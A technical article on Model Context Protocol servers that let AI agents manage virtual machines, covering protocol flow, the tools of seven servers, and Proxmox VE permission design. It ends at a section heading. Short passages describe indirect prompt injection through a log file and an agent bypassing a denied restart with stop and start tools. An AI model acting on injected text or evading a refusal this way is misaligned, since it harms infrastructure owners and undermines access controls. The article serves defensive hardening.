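# Model Context Protocol servers for hypervisors and virtual machines: permissions and attack surface

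## How does an agent manage virtual machines through the Model Context Protocol?

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server for a hypervisor is a program that lets a language model administer virtual machines. An agent, which is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result, can use such a server to list the machines in a data centre or to restart, copy or delete one. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems, and developers have since written servers for calendars, databases, code repositories and the platforms that run virtual machines. Without MCP, as Granados (2026) describes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out one by one. With a server attached, the agent can carry out the steps itself, so nobody has to read them unless some part of the system requires it.

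### Hypervisors, guests and the management interface

A virtual machine is a computer implemented in software. It has its own operating system and uses a share of a physical computer's processor, memory, disks and network connection. Software called a hypervisor allocates these resources, which lets several virtual machines run on one physical computer, and keeps the machines isolated from each other. The physical computer and its hypervisor are called the host, and each virtual machine is called a guest. A small firm might run its mail, accounts and a test system as three guests on one host. If an intruder takes over the test system, the hypervisor should still keep that intruder out of the accounts.

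Administrators do most of their work on virtual machines, storage and networks through a management API (the set of requests a program accepts from other programs). Proxmox VE, an open-source platform, offers an HTTP API on each host, while VMware vSphere uses a central server, vCenter, to manage many hosts. Libvirt, a programming library and background service, commonly drives QEMU, which emulates a guest's hardware on Linux. In Red Hat's OpenShift Virtualization, virtual machines are objects in a Kubernetes cluster, and administrators manage them through the Kubernetes API.

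An account with broad rights in the management interface can act on every guest from outside, whereas a guest's administrator controls only that guest. The account can cut a guest's power, copy its disk and read the copy elsewhere, restore the guest to an earlier state, or delete it. The guest's own passwords and firewall offer little protection because they work only inside the guest. Disk encryption inside the guest does protect a copied disk, though less so if the copy includes the guest's memory, which holds the key while the machine runs. Many sites also manage backups through the same interface, so one account may be able to reach both a machine and its backups. Administrators therefore tend to guard the management interface more closely than any single guest, often by putting it on a separate network.

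A guest agent, a small program inside the virtual machine that carries out requests from the hypervisor, further weakens the separation between the host and the virtual machine. It handles tasks such as reporting the guest's network address, pausing disk writes during a backup, and shutting down cleanly. The QEMU guest agent can also run arbitrary programs, normally with the highest privileges in the guest, if the guest's administrator has left that function on. VMware's counterpart can also start programs, but the caller generally has to log in with an account that exists inside the guest. A caller with sufficient rights on the management interface can run programs through the QEMU agent without such a login.

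### The parts of MCP

The AI application is the program the user has open, such as a chat window or a code editor. It runs the model, or calls it over the network, and connects it to MCP servers. (The specification calls this program the "host", which could be confused with the machine that runs the virtual machines.) The application contains one or more clients, each of which communicates with exactly one server. The server offers operations to the application and carries them out with its own credentials or the user's.

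Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the AI application responsible for consent, security policy and the full conversation history. Servers should receive only the context they need, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This is sensible for privacy, since a calendar server does not need an administrator's notes on a security incident. However, a hypervisor server receives "restart" and "101" without the earlier messages, so it cannot check whether the call fits what the user wanted.

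A server offers operations called tools. Each tool has a name, usually a plain-language description, and a schema that lists its parameters and their types. The model receives all three, and they make up most of the information it has about the operation. The official Model Context Protocol page on tools describes the design as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke tools based on its interpretation of the situation and the user's prompt. A server may also attach annotations, which can label a tool as read-only or destructive, for example. Annotations don't enforce anything, and clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Existing hypervisor servers vary considerably in which tools they offer and how many.

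Client and server exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a convention for writing a request to another program as structured text, with a method, parameters and an identifying number. The messages travel in one of two ways:

- With the stdio transport, the client starts the server as a subprocess, and the two exchange lines of text over its standard input and output. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) sets out the rules, down to the ban on line breaks inside a message.
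- With the HTTP transport (the current form is "Streamable HTTP"), the server runs as an independent process that can handle many clients, and each message from a client is a new HTTP request, as the official Model Context Protocol page on transports explains.

The choice between a stdio server and an HTTP server determines where a powerful secret is stored: the password or API token that the server uses to reach the virtual machines' management interface. An API token lets a program use that interface without a password login. A stdio server typically runs on the administrator's computer, and the secret is stored there too. An HTTP server can hold one secret for a whole team, so its operator has to control who may connect.

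Management interfaces usually sit on private networks, which used to make them hard for cloud-based AI applications to reach. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) lists a research preview of "MCP tunnels", which connect Claude models to servers inside a private network without a public endpoint or an inbound firewall rule.

### The revision of July 2026

The current version of the protocol is dated 28 July 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol page on versioning. Under earlier versions, a client and a server began with a handshake to agree on a protocol version and list the optional features each supported. Over HTTP, the server could then issue a session ID for the client to include in every later request. The release post on the official Model Context Protocol (2026) blog announces the removal of both the handshake and the session ID. Each request now carries the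 protocol version, the client's capabilities and normally the client's name in a field named `_meta`. A client can send a `server/discover` request first to learn what a server supports, but it doesn't have to.

The maintainers made the change mainly to let large services spread requests over many copies of a server, but some of its side effects matter more to someone running virtual machines.

HTTP requests must now include the method and the tool name in their headers. A gateway between client and server can therefore block a deletion tool by name without parsing the message. A server that reads the body must reject a request if its header and body do not match.

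A server can also pause a call to ask for input. It returns a result of type `input_required` with its question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. In the release post, Supabase, a database company, welcomes this as a way to confirm with the user before a query deletes data. A hypervisor server could do the same before it deletes a disk. But the approval reaches the server as a field with the value "accept", and the server relies on the AI application to ensure that a person chose it.

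According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, a client must reissue a request under a new ID if the response stream breaks before the answer arrives. This is harmless for a request to list virtual machines. But if the original request had already reached the hypervisor, reissuing it could restart a virtual machine twice or create two copies of it, unless the server's developer has provided for duplicate requests.

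Older servers remain in use alongside the new kind. The specification calls the new generation "modern" and the old one "legacy". Under its procedure, a client that doesn't know which kind it has reached sends `server/discover`, and falls back to the handshake if it gets an unrecognised error or no reply. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol Versions*, which documents the official Ruby toolkit, lists four handshake-era versions that the toolkit still supports, going back to the first, from November 2024. On the new version's release day, Anthropic was still rolling out support for it across its products. These sources don't show how many old servers remain, but a hobbyist's Proxmox VE server from 2025 will stay on the old version unless someone updates it.

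The protocol revision has a limited effect on permissions, because neither version determines which account an MCP server uses on Proxmox VE or vCenter, or what that account may do there.

### "Restart VM 101", step by step

Suppose an administrator types "restart VM 101" into an AI application connected to an MCP server for Proxmox VE. The server and its tool are invented for this example, but the messages follow the MCP specification.

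The client first needs the list of tools. It sends a `tools/list` request, or uses a copy it has kept from earlier, and the AI application places the tool definitions in the text that the model reads, alongside the administrator's message. One of the definitions looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "restart_vm",
  "description": "Restart a virtual machine",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
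    "properties": { "vmid": { "type": "integer" } },
    "required": ["vmid"]
  }
}
```

The model has no connection to the data centre. It produces text, in this case a structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in its parameters. The client wraps that text in a request, shortened here:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "restart_vm",
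    "arguments": { "vmid": 101 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The **AI application** is the first component to decide whether the request is allowed. Before the request leaves, the application can send the call, refuse it, or show it to the administrator and wait. The Model Context Protocol page on tools recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that the application display the inputs before sending them. Both recommendations use "should" rather than "must", so an application that sends every call without asking still conforms to the protocol. If the administrator sees a prompt, the number is the part worth reading, because the request would be equally well formed if the model had written 110 instead of 101.

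**The server** is the second decision point. It must validate inputs and apply access controls, but the specification lets the developer decide what those controls are. Our invented server might check only that 101 is a whole number. A stricter one might limit the agent to listed guests, or run in a read-only mode without `restart_vm`. A server may also return different tool lists to callers with different authorization.

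If the server accepts the call, it translates it into a Proxmox VE request, which involves choices the model didn't make. The request must name the host the guest is on, so the server looks that up. Proxmox VE also has two operations that a person might call a restart. "Reboot" sends the guest a shutdown request and then starts it again, while "reset" acts like the reset button on a physical computer and can lose whatever the guest had not yet written to disk. The developer picked one, but the tool's description reads "Restart a virtual machine" in either case, so neither the model nor the administrator can tell which from the definition. The server then sends an HTTP request with its API token attached and a path that contains the host's name, the number 101 and the word for the action.

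The request now reaches **the management interface**, the third decision point. Proxmox VE looks up the account behind the token and checks whether an access rule gives that account the privilege to control VM 101's power. A privilege permits one kind of action, a role is a set of privileges, and an access rule gives an account a role on a particular object. If the rule exists, Proxmox VE starts the task and returns an identifier for it.

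The server turns the reply into a line of text such as "Restart of VM 101 started", and the client passes it to the model, which writes an answer for the administrator. The word "started" is accurate because the task continues after the reply and can still fail. To report success, the server has to check the task again later.

A refusal returns by the same route. The server reports it as a tool execution error, and applications should pass such errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. Retrying is useful in the specification's example, a travel date in the past, but less clearly desirable after "permission denied". A model that cannot restart a guest may find that it can stop and start the guest with two other tools. Whether this is helpful or circumvents the restriction depends on why the restriction was there.

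### What the management interface can see

Of the three points, only the management interface checks every request, including those from a script or a person at the web console. It also has the least information about an agent's request. If the administrator never mentioned VM 101 and the model wrote the call because of an instruction in a log file, the AI application would at least have the log file and the conversation. Proxmox VE would receive the same path, number and token as before, and would record the same account in its log.

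The identity of the user who made a request can be lost, as well as the reason for it. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* argues that a server cannot know which user initiated a call, because the protocol does not inherently carry user context from the AI application. This is slightly too general, since an HTTP server can require authorization on every request and so tell its callers apart. But the server need not pass their identities on to the management interface. In the simplest arrangement, the server has one token in its configuration, so if ten colleagues use it, the management interface attributes all their requests to the same account.

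Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it. Its reasons include that passthrough lets clients bypass controls such as rate limits and makes logs confusing. A server therefore cannot identify its users to vCenter by forwarding their vCenter tokens, and needs another method, such as a separate vCenter credential for each user.

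A server that one person runs locally can avoid the problem by using that person's own login. Servers for OpenShift Virtualization can do this because Kubernetes users commonly keep their credentials in a file that other programs can read. The log then shows the name of the credential's owner, but it would show the same name if the instruction had come from the log file.

The number 101 does not itself protect the virtual machine. The specification's guidance for tool developers warns that a handle, an identifier the server issues for use in later calls, "is a name, not a capability", so having one should not count as proof of the caller's rights. Proxmox VE suggests virtual machine numbers in sequence, which makes them easier to guess than most handles. If the server has no checks of its own, only the access rules on the server's account stop an agent with access to VM 101 from reaching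 VM 102. How far administrators can restrict that account depends on the platform's permission system.

### Three terms for how this goes wrong

Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in data the agent reads, such as a log file or a web page, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. *Securing Model Context Protocol (MCP) Servers*, a guide by the security vendor Corgea, rates it as more dangerous with MCP than in a chatbot because the model has tools to act on what it reads.

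Command injection is a flaw in which the operating system runs input as a command when it was meant as data. A server would have this flaw if it inserted a virtual machine's name into a command line without checking it, because the name could contain a second command.

A program is a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its authority to do something they aren't authorized to do themselves. For example, an MCP server that holds a hypervisor administrator's token is a confused deputy if it restarts VM 101 for a colleague whose own account lacks permission to restart it.

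The official security guidance uses "confused deputy" in a narrower sense, for servers that sign in to an outside service through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one program to act for them on another without sharing a password. If such a server presents the same identity to the outside service for all its clients, and the user's browser still holds a record of an earlier consent, an attacker's link can lead to a sign-in that skips the consent screen and gives the resulting access to the attacker. A Proxmox VE server with a fixed API token has no consent screen to skip, but it can still be a confused deputy in the older, broader sense whenever it acts on a call without identifying whose request it is.

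## Which operations do the existing servers offer?

An agent can only request operations that its MCP server has a tool for, so the choice of server sets a first limit on what it can do. One of the smaller servers lets an agent restart or clone a guest but has no tool for opening a firewall port. The largest of the seven servers below also lets it create user accounts on the platform and give them rights. The servers range from 5 virtual machine tools to 286 tools in total. Red Hat publishes one, and the other six are community projects.

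### Who maintains the servers

Two of the servers manage Proxmox VE. The GitHub user antonio-mello-ai maintains mcp-proxmox under the open-source MIT licence. Glama's *mcp-proxmox*, a directory page that reproduces the project's README, lists 34 tools. The GitHub user GethosTheWalrus publishes Proxmox MCP Server, and the Python Package Index page *Proxmox MCP Server* lists 286 tools. Neither README indicates whether the software is ready for production.

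For vSphere, the GitHub user ISH2YU maintains VMware MCP, which has 27 tools according to Glama's *VMware MCP*. Its more than 200 automated tests run against a simulated vCenter, so they can't detect cases where a real one behaves differently. Supported Systems' *mcvsphere* has 94 tools according to its README, but the README's tables list only 87, and its download instructions still contain the placeholder "yourusername". Administrators can find out what this server offers more reliably by sending it a `tools/list` request than by reading the README.

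rzippert, in *libvirt-mcp*, documents 13 tools for guests on remote libvirt hosts, which the server reaches over SSH, a protocol for logging in to another computer securely. The developer publishes a ready-built container image but keeps the source repository private, which makes the program harder for outsiders to review. The last community project, mcqemu, starts QEMU guests on the computer where the server itself runs, so it suits a developer who needs test machines better than it suits a data centre. PyPI's *mcqemu* shows a single release, numbered 2026.8.18, without the provenance record that would let a user verify where the package came from.

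Red Hat's product, the MCP server for Red Hat OpenShift, has a small group of tools for virtual machines and a larger one for Kubernetes in general. Red Hat is the only one of these maintainers to assign a formal support status, but its documentation is inconsistent about the virtual machine tools:

- The documentation of OKD, the community edition of OpenShift, labels the server a Technology Preview on the page about these tools. Red Hat doesn't recommend such features for production and warns that they may be incomplete.
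- Red Hat's *MCP server*, the guide for OpenShift 4.22, gives the same status to the server as a whole but lists the virtual machine tools as a Developer Preview, an earlier stage.
- A newer OKD guide, for version 5.0, omits the virtual machine tools from its table of available tool groups.

OpenShift 5 became generally available in November 2026 with support for MCP servers, as Help Net Security's *Red Hat OpenShift 5 brings autonomous troubleshooting to hybrid clouds* (2026) reported. That announcement covers the platform but not the status of the virtual machine tools, so it seems safest to treat them as a preview. Red Hat's separate server for diagnosing Linux systems moved from Developer Preview to general availability with Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.3, according to Linuxiac's *RHEL 10.3 Released with Linux Kernel 6.12, GCC 16, and Sealed Images*.

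### The operations compared

The table is based on each project's documentation. A snapshot is a saved state of a guest that an administrator can restore later. In the last row, "general tools" means the Kubernetes tools that come with Red Hat's virtual machine tools.

| Server | Read inventory | Power | Snapshots | Create and clone | Delete | Commands in guests | Networks and firewalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
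| *mcp-proxmox* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both | Stopped guests | Yes | Firewall rules |
| *Proxmox MCP Server* | Yes | Yes, including all guests on a host | Yes | Both | Guests, disks and backups | Yes, plus files and passwords | Firewalls, host interfaces and virtual networks |
| *VMware MCP* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Clone, or deploy from a template | Powered-off guests | No | Read only |
| *mcvsphere* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both | Yes | Yes, plus files | Guests' network adapters |
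| *libvirt-mcp* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Clone from a template | Yes, disks optional | No | No |
| *mcqemu* | Guests it manages | Yes | Yes | Create, or copy a base image | Disposable sandboxes | Yes, plus files | Port forwarding at launch |
| Red Hat's virtual machine tools | Guest details; the rest through general tools | Yes | Through general tools | Both | Through general tools | No | Extra networks at creation; the rest through general tools |

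VMware MCP has 27 tools, 19 of which only retrieve information, such as performance counters, alarms and recent events. If a name matches several objects, the server returns the candidates instead of picking one, which lowers the risk that the model acts on the wrong guest.

The names of tools that control a guest's power can be a poor guide to what they do. Libvirt calls a guest a "domain", and destroying a domain means cutting its power. rzippert's `force_destroy_domain` therefore stops a guest, while `delete_domain` removes it. In mcqemu, however, `sandbox_destroy` stops a guest and also deletes the disk file that holds its changes. A model, or a person approving its calls, needs the tools' descriptions to tell which "destroy" operation deletes data on disk.

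Most power-control tools act on one guest per call. Proxmox MCP Server also has `stopall_node`, which stops every virtual machine and container on a host, and `bulk_shutdown_guests`, which shuts down guests across the cluster.

The servers differ in how much they can delete. VMware MCP deletes a guest together with its disks, but not while the guest is powered on. rzippert's server has a separate parameter, `wipe_disks`, for removing the disks. Proxmox MCP Server can delete the most. It can delete individual disk volumes, remove old backups, and write a new partition table to a physical disk, which destroys all the data on it.

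Four of the seven servers can run commands inside guests. mcvsphere uses VMware Tools, while mcp-proxmox, Proxmox MCP Server and mcqemu use the QEMU guest agent. All except mcp-proxmox can also read and write files in the guest, and Proxmox MCP Server can set a guest user's password.

Some servers offer ways into a guest that need no guest agent. mcqemu can take screenshots and send keystrokes and mouse clicks, which is enough to work through an operating system's installer. mcvsphere can set up a serial port that gives network access to the guest's text console. With mcp-proxmox, an agent can change the username, password and SSH keys that the host supplies to cloud-init, a program that configures a guest as it starts. An administrator who wants to keep an agent out of guests therefore has to consider these operations as well as the command tools. Of these operations, libvirt-mcp offers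 only screenshots, and VMware MCP offers none.

The servers can also change networks in several ways. mcp-proxmox can add and delete firewall rules for a single guest, a host or the whole cluster. Proxmox MCP Server can also create network interfaces on a host and define virtual networks. mcvsphere has no firewall tools, but its `change_nic_network` moves a guest's adapter to a different network, where a firewall that used to protect the guest may no longer filter its traffic. mcvsphere can also start and stop services on the host.

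### A wrapper for the whole API, or a few tasks

Proxmox MCP Server is close to a thin wrapper, a program that turns each API request into a tool and adds little of its own. Its tools cover storage, clustering and certificates as well as guests. Another tool, `proxmox_api_raw`, makes arbitrary calls to the Proxmox VE API for anything without a dedicated tool. With this design, the developer doesn't have to predict what administrators will want, but the tools for creating users, API tokens and access rules are in the same list as the tool for restarting a guest. Whether those calls succeed depends on the account behind the server's token.

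A long list of tools also gives the model more to read. The Kubernetes server that Red Hat's product is based on lets users choose which groups of tools to enable. PyPI's *Kubernetes MCP Server* says that enabling only the necessary groups can shorten the input and help the model select the right tool.

Proxmox MCP Server has an optional mode that lists only three tools: `route_tools`, `call_routed_tool` and `proxmox_api_raw`. The model sends `route_tools` a description of what it needs, `route_tools` finds suitable tools, and the model runs one through `call_routed_tool`. The shorter list saves a good deal of text, but a request to list guests and a request to delete one now have the same tool name. An AI application that approves calls by name, or a gateway that blocks them by name, can't tell the two apart unless it also examines the parameters.

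Smaller servers have a milder version of this problem. VMware MCP's `vsphere_change_vm_power_state` tool covers seven actions, from a clean shutdown to an immediate power cut. mcvsphere instead has six separate power tools, so an administrator could allow `shutdown_guest` and block `power_off_vm` by name.

Red Hat's virtual machine tools take a task-level approach: each tool corresponds to something a user might ask for, and the server works out the details. OKD documents five:

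- `vm_create` makes a new virtual machine from a description such as "small" and "Fedora".
- `vm_create_from_template` makes one from a template in the same namespace, which is a named division of a Kubernetes cluster.
- `vm_clone` copies an existing virtual machine under a new name.
- `vm_lifecycle` starts, stops, restarts, pauses and unpauses a virtual machine.
- `vm_guest_info` retrieves details from the guest agent, including the operating system, the network addresses and the users currently logged in.

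The model can call `vm_create` without specifying where the cluster keeps its disk images, because the server looks for a matching source in the cluster and otherwise uses a standard image for the requested operating system. The server also turns "small" into an instance type, a preset amount of processor and memory. mcp-proxmox instead takes values for the processor, memory, disk and network, although it uses a guest's number to look up its host when asked for the guest's status.

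Unless the call sets `autostart`, `vm_create` leaves the new machine halted, so a person can inspect it before it runs. A halted machine that the model created by mistake may take up storage, but it uses no processor time and exposes nothing to the network.

The "start" action in `vm_lifecycle` sets the machine's run strategy to "Always", which makes Kubernetes keep the machine running. If someone later shuts the guest down from inside, Kubernetes starts it again. A user who asked only to switch the machine on might not expect this.

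Red Hat also supplies three prompts, which are prewritten instructions that guide the model through a longer job. One collects the status, logs and events of a virtual machine that won't start, and another reports on the health of OpenShift Virtualization. The third prepares a reusable Windows image by running a pipeline that downloads the installer from an address the user provides, creates a virtual machine and installs Windows on it. Red Hat's issue tracker lists plans for "additional high level workflows" for the virtual machine tools, but the work is still marked "To Do".

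mcqemu combines the two approaches. It has low-level tools for resizing and converting disk images, and a `sandbox_vm` tool that creates a temporary disk, starts a guest from it and waits for the guest agent to respond.

In its announcement of the Technology Preview, Red Hat says it ran AI agents against the server with mcpchecker, an open-source testing framework, to check that different models could find and successfully use its tools. The announcement gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how much more reliably agents use a short list of task-level tools than a long list.

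Servers with similar tools can also differ in how they carry out a call. Red Hat's server sends requests directly to the Kubernetes API. kubectl-mcp-server, a community project on Glama, has tools for the same kind of virtual machine but runs the `kubectl` command-line program instead. Running another program this way carries a risk of command injection.

### What Red Hat's general tools add

Red Hat's five virtual machine tools can't delete a virtual machine or run a command inside one. The general Kubernetes tools in the same server can delete virtual machines and partly support running commands inside them.

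`resources_delete` deletes a Kubernetes object of any type, including a virtual machine, given its type and name. `resources_create_or_update` lets an agent change a virtual machine's definition, create a snapshot or alter network rules, since Kubernetes represents all of these as objects.

`pods_exec` runs a command in a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers, rather than in a guest. OpenShift Virtualization runs the QEMU process for each active guest in a virt-launcher pod. An agent with `pods_exec` and sufficient rights could therefore reach the software that runs the guest, even without a tool for the guest itself.

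An administrator who enables the virtual machine tools will usually get these general tools as well. In the OpenShift 4.22 guide, Red Hat lists the general group, `core`, as on by default and the virtual machine group as off. The OKD 5.0 guide describes `core` as always on. An administrator can still disable individual tools, including `resources_delete`, in the configuration file.

The default settings have become stricter since the early releases. In September 2025, Red Hat (2025) described the Kubernetes server, then a developer preview for OpenShift, as having full control of the cluster by default. Red Hat's later announcement describes the OpenShift product as read-only until an administrator enables write operations. In version 0.0.58 of the community Kubernetes server, read-only mode was off by default, according to its PyPI page. That version had only three virtual machine tools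 and lacked the ones for templates and guest details.

### Listings, ratings and actual use

The documentation for these seven servers gives no figures for users or installations. Directory listings show that a server is available, but they are little evidence that anyone runs it on real infrastructure. For example, the Claude Marketplaces entry for the Kubernetes server repeats the developers' own feature list.

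Some directories also rate servers, but on other criteria. Glama gives the description of VMware MCP's power tool five out of five for how well it would help a model choose the tool and fill in its parameters. It gives libvirt-mcp's licence an A and marks the server's quality as "not tested". PyPI warns users that it distributes packages and doesn't audit them.

Red Hat can measure use of its own server, but only for customers who opt in. The data are total numbers of tool calls, failed calls and HTTP requests, with no details of individual calls. A hundred requests to list containers would look the same as a hundred requests to create virtual machines.

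## What permissions does such a server need, and how are they granted?

An MCP server with a deletion tool can't delete anything if its account on the management interface lacks the privilege to do so. An account with too many privileges is a risk even if the server has few tools, because anyone who obtains the account's credential can call the management interface directly.

In principle, the account needs only the privileges that the management interface checks for the server's calls. Restarting one virtual machine on Proxmox VE requires two privileges. The setup guides for Proxmox VE servers discussed below all offer full access as an easy alternative, and three use the root account as their example.

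### How Proxmox VE grants access

Proxmox VE identifies an account by a username and a realm, which is the system that checks its login. `root@pam` is the root user of the host's Linux system, while `mcp@pve` would exist only in Proxmox VE's own user database. According to Proxmox's *User Management*, root is "an unconfined administrator" that nobody can delete. Other accounts get their rights from access rules.

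An access rule combines a path, a role and an account, which can be a user, a group or a token. The path works like a folder path and determines where the rule applies:

- `/` covers everything.
- `/vms` covers all guests, and `/vms/101` covers one of them.
- `/nodes/{node}` covers a host, and `/storage/{storeid}` covers a storage location.
- `/access` covers users, groups and realms.

Before version 9, Proxmox listed 41 privileges, some much narrower than others. Eight cover changes to a guest's configuration, so an administrator can let an agent change a guest's memory without letting it change the disks. However, the single privilege `VM.PowerMgmt` covers start, stop, reset and shutdown. An administrator who lets an agent restart a guest therefore also lets it cut the guest's power, unless the MCP server or the AI application prevents that.

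Administrators can only grant privileges through a role. They can define their own roles or use predefined ones, of which these are the most relevant to an MCP server:

| Role | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `PVEAuditor` | Read-only access |
| `PVEVMUser` | Viewing guests, backups, power, console and CD-ROM settings |
| `PVEVMAdmin` | Full administration of guests |
| `PVEAdmin` | Most tasks, except changes to system settings and permissions |
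| `Administrator` | Every privilege |

By default, a rule applies to its own path and every path below it, and a rule on a deeper path replaces the inherited one. An account with `PVEVMAdmin` on `/vms` and `PVEAuditor` on `/vms/102` can delete VM 101 but can only view VM 102. A rule for an individual user replaces the rules the user would get from a group. The `NoAccess` role cancels all other roles on the same path.

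An administrator could thus give an agent access to all guests and then exclude the important ones. But the broad rule also covers any guest created later, until someone excludes it. With separate rules for individual guests, the agent can't reach a new guest until someone adds a rule, and forgetting to add one is less harmful than forgetting an exclusion.

Resource pools are a compromise between the two. A pool is a named set of guests and storage, and a rule on the pool applies to all its members. An administrator could put the test machines in one pool and give the agent a role on it. Anyone who later adds a production machine to that pool also gives the agent access to it, without editing an access rule.

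Help Net Security's *Proxmox 9.3 adds production snapshots for SAN-backed VMs* (2026) reports that guests now have an identity that persists when their number changes. This helps backup software recognise a guest, but the access paths that Proxmox documents identify guests by number. An administrator who restores VM 101 as VM 201 should therefore check which rules cover the copy.

The privilege `VM.Allocate` lets an account create and remove guests. On a guest's path, it also lets the account give other accounts a subset of its own privileges, even without `Permissions.Modify`, the general privilege for changing permissions. In Proxmox's example, a user with `PVEVMAdmin` can assign someone else `PVEVMUser` but not `PVEAdmin`.

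### Tokens and effective permissions

An API token belongs to a user, and its name includes that user's name. For example, `root@pam!mcp` is a token called "mcp" that belongs to root. An administrator can give the token an expiry date or revoke it without disabling the user. The token's permissions depend on the user's permissions and on the privilege separation setting.

For a path *p*, let *U(p)* be the user's privileges there and *T(p)* the privileges that access rules give the token itself. The token's effective privileges *E(p)* are:

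- With privilege separation: *E(p) = U(p) ∩ T(p)*, the privileges that both the user and the token have.
- Without privilege separation: *E(p) = U(p)*, all of the user's privileges.

The table applies the rule to five cases.

| User's access | Token's setting and access | What the token can do |
|---|---|---|
| `PVEVMAdmin` on `/vms` | Separated, no rule | Nothing that requires a privilege |
| `PVEVMAdmin` on `/vms` | Separated, `PVEAuditor` on `/vms` | View all guests |
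| `PVEAuditor` on `/vms` | Separated, `Administrator` on `/` | View all guests |
| `PVEVMAdmin` on `/vms` | Not separated | Administer all guests |
| `root@pam` | Not separated | Use every privilege on every path |

The first case is what someone gets by creating a separated token and connecting an MCP server straight away, so the server's first useful call is likely to fail. The second is Proxmox's own example of a token for monitoring. The third shows that a token can't exceed its user's rights, however broad the token's own rule is.

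The setting also affects which privileges a token gains when its user later receives more. If the user joins a group of administrators, an unseparated token immediately gains the group's privileges, while a separated token gains only those its own rules already include. A separated token limited to `PVEAuditor` therefore stays read-only, while one with `Administrator` on `/` gains as much as the user does.

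### Restarting VM 101 with the fewest privileges

The invented server from the earlier example has one job, to restart VM 101. The patch that added the reboot call, Proxmox's *api*, makes the call check a single privilege, `VM.PowerMgmt` on the guest's path. The server also has to find out which host the guest is on and, ideally, whether it came back up. For that it needs `VM.Audit`, the privilege for viewing a guest. An administrator can set up this access with five commands:

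```
pveum role add RestartVM --privs "VM.Audit VM.PowerMgmt"
pveum user add mcp@pve
pveum acl modify /vms/101 -user mcp@pve -role RestartVM
pveum user token add mcp@pve agent -privsep 1
pveum acl modify /vms/101 -token 'mcp@pve!agent' -role RestartVM
```

The third and fifth commands grant the same role to the user and to the token, because a separated token needs both grants. If the model writes 102 instead of 101, Proxmox VE refuses the call, since neither the user nor the token has a role on `/vms/102`. The refusal doesn't depend on how the MCP server is written or on whether anyone read the approval prompt.

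An administrator could get the same result with less work by leaving out privilege separation. The user `mcp@pve` has only the rights in this role, so a token with all of that user's rights is just as limited. Privilege separation matters most when the token belongs to someone who needs broader rights for other work on the platform.

Even a role meant for power control can include more permissions than that task requires. The example role `VM_Power-only` in Proxmox's documentation contains both `VM.PowerMgmt` and `VM.Console`. An agent doesn't need the console to restart a guest, though a person might want it to watch the guest boot.

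### What the setup guides recommend

The README for mcp-proxmox, as Glama reproduces it, gives users two choices when they create a token. They can untick "Privilege Separation" for full access, or they can assign specific privileges from a list of 15:

| Purpose | Privileges listed |
|---|---|
| Viewing guests, hosts and storage | `VM.Audit`, `Sys.Audit`, `Datastore.Audit` |
| Starting, stopping and restarting guests | `VM.PowerMgmt` |
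| Creating, deleting, copying, moving and saving guests | `VM.Allocate`, `VM.Clone`, `VM.Migrate`, `VM.Snapshot` |
| Changing guests | `VM.Config.CPU`, `VM.Config.Memory`, `VM.Config.Disk`, `VM.Config.Cloudinit` |
| Allocating disk space | `Datastore.AllocateSpace` |
| Managing firewall rules | `Sys.Modify` |
| "Metrics" | `VM.Monitor` |

Fifteen privileges are reasonable for a server with 34 tools, and the README explains what each is for, so someone who only wants restarts can pick out the two they need. But it doesn't say which paths to grant them on. The list mixes privileges for guests, hosts and storage, so the simplest way to follow it is to put all 15 in one role and assign that role on `/`, where it covers every guest in the data centre. The role would also include `Sys.Modify`, which Proxmox says administrators should handle with care because it allows dangerous changes to the system.

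The list is also incomplete. It lacks `VM.Backup`, the privilege for backing up and restoring guests, although the server has tools for both. It also lacks `VM.Config.Network`, which covers network devices, and `SDN.Use`, which covers access to network bridges, although the server can create guests with a network connection. A user who assigns all 15 listed privileges should therefore expect some calls to fail.

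How much a user gives away by unticking privilege separation depends on which user owns the token. mcp-proxmox leaves this open with the placeholder `user@pam!mcp`. Guides for three other community servers use root:

- Playbooks' *Proxmox MCP server*, a directory page for a project called ProxmoxMCP-Plus, gives `root@pam` as the example of a user to select and suggests unticking privilege separation "if you want full access". Its sample configuration file has a placeholder in the `pve` realm instead.
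- SoyRage Agency's server, which Glama lists, also uses `root@pam`. The guide recommends `PVEAdmin` on `/` for full control and `PVEAuditor` for read-only use.
- Pkg Stats' *Proxmox MCP Server (Node.js Edition)*, a page about a project by the GitHub user gilby125, again uses `root@pam`. It tells users to untick privilege separation for full access or to leave it ticked for limited permissions.

SoyRage's guide mentions unticking privilege separation as an alternative to adding a rule for the token. On a root account, this gives the token all of root's privileges, including the ability to change permissions and the hosts' system settings, which a separated token with `PVEAdmin` can't do. Anyone with the token could therefore create a new administrator account that would still exist after someone revoked the token.

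The gilby125 guide also recommends ten permissions for the server's "elevated" mode. One of them, `VM.Config`, isn't on Proxmox's list, which has only eight narrower privileges that start with `VM.Config`. Another is `Datastore.Allocate`, which lets an account delete disk volumes and remove whole storage locations from the configuration. For new disks, mcp-proxmox requires only `Datastore.AllocateSpace`. The two projects offer many of the same operations, so a user can't assume a guide lists only the permissions a server needs.

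These documentation examples don't show which accounts people really use. But hurried readers copy examples, and root may be the only account on a home server.

Root is sometimes necessary because Proxmox VE reserves a few API calls for it, whatever roles other accounts have. Maddes lists several in *API Special Cases*, on the Proxmox forum, including calls for managing certificates and some uses of the backup call. Maddes made the list to confine root to the cases that require it, which don't include an ordinary restart.

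### The privilege that mcp-proxmox lists "for metrics"

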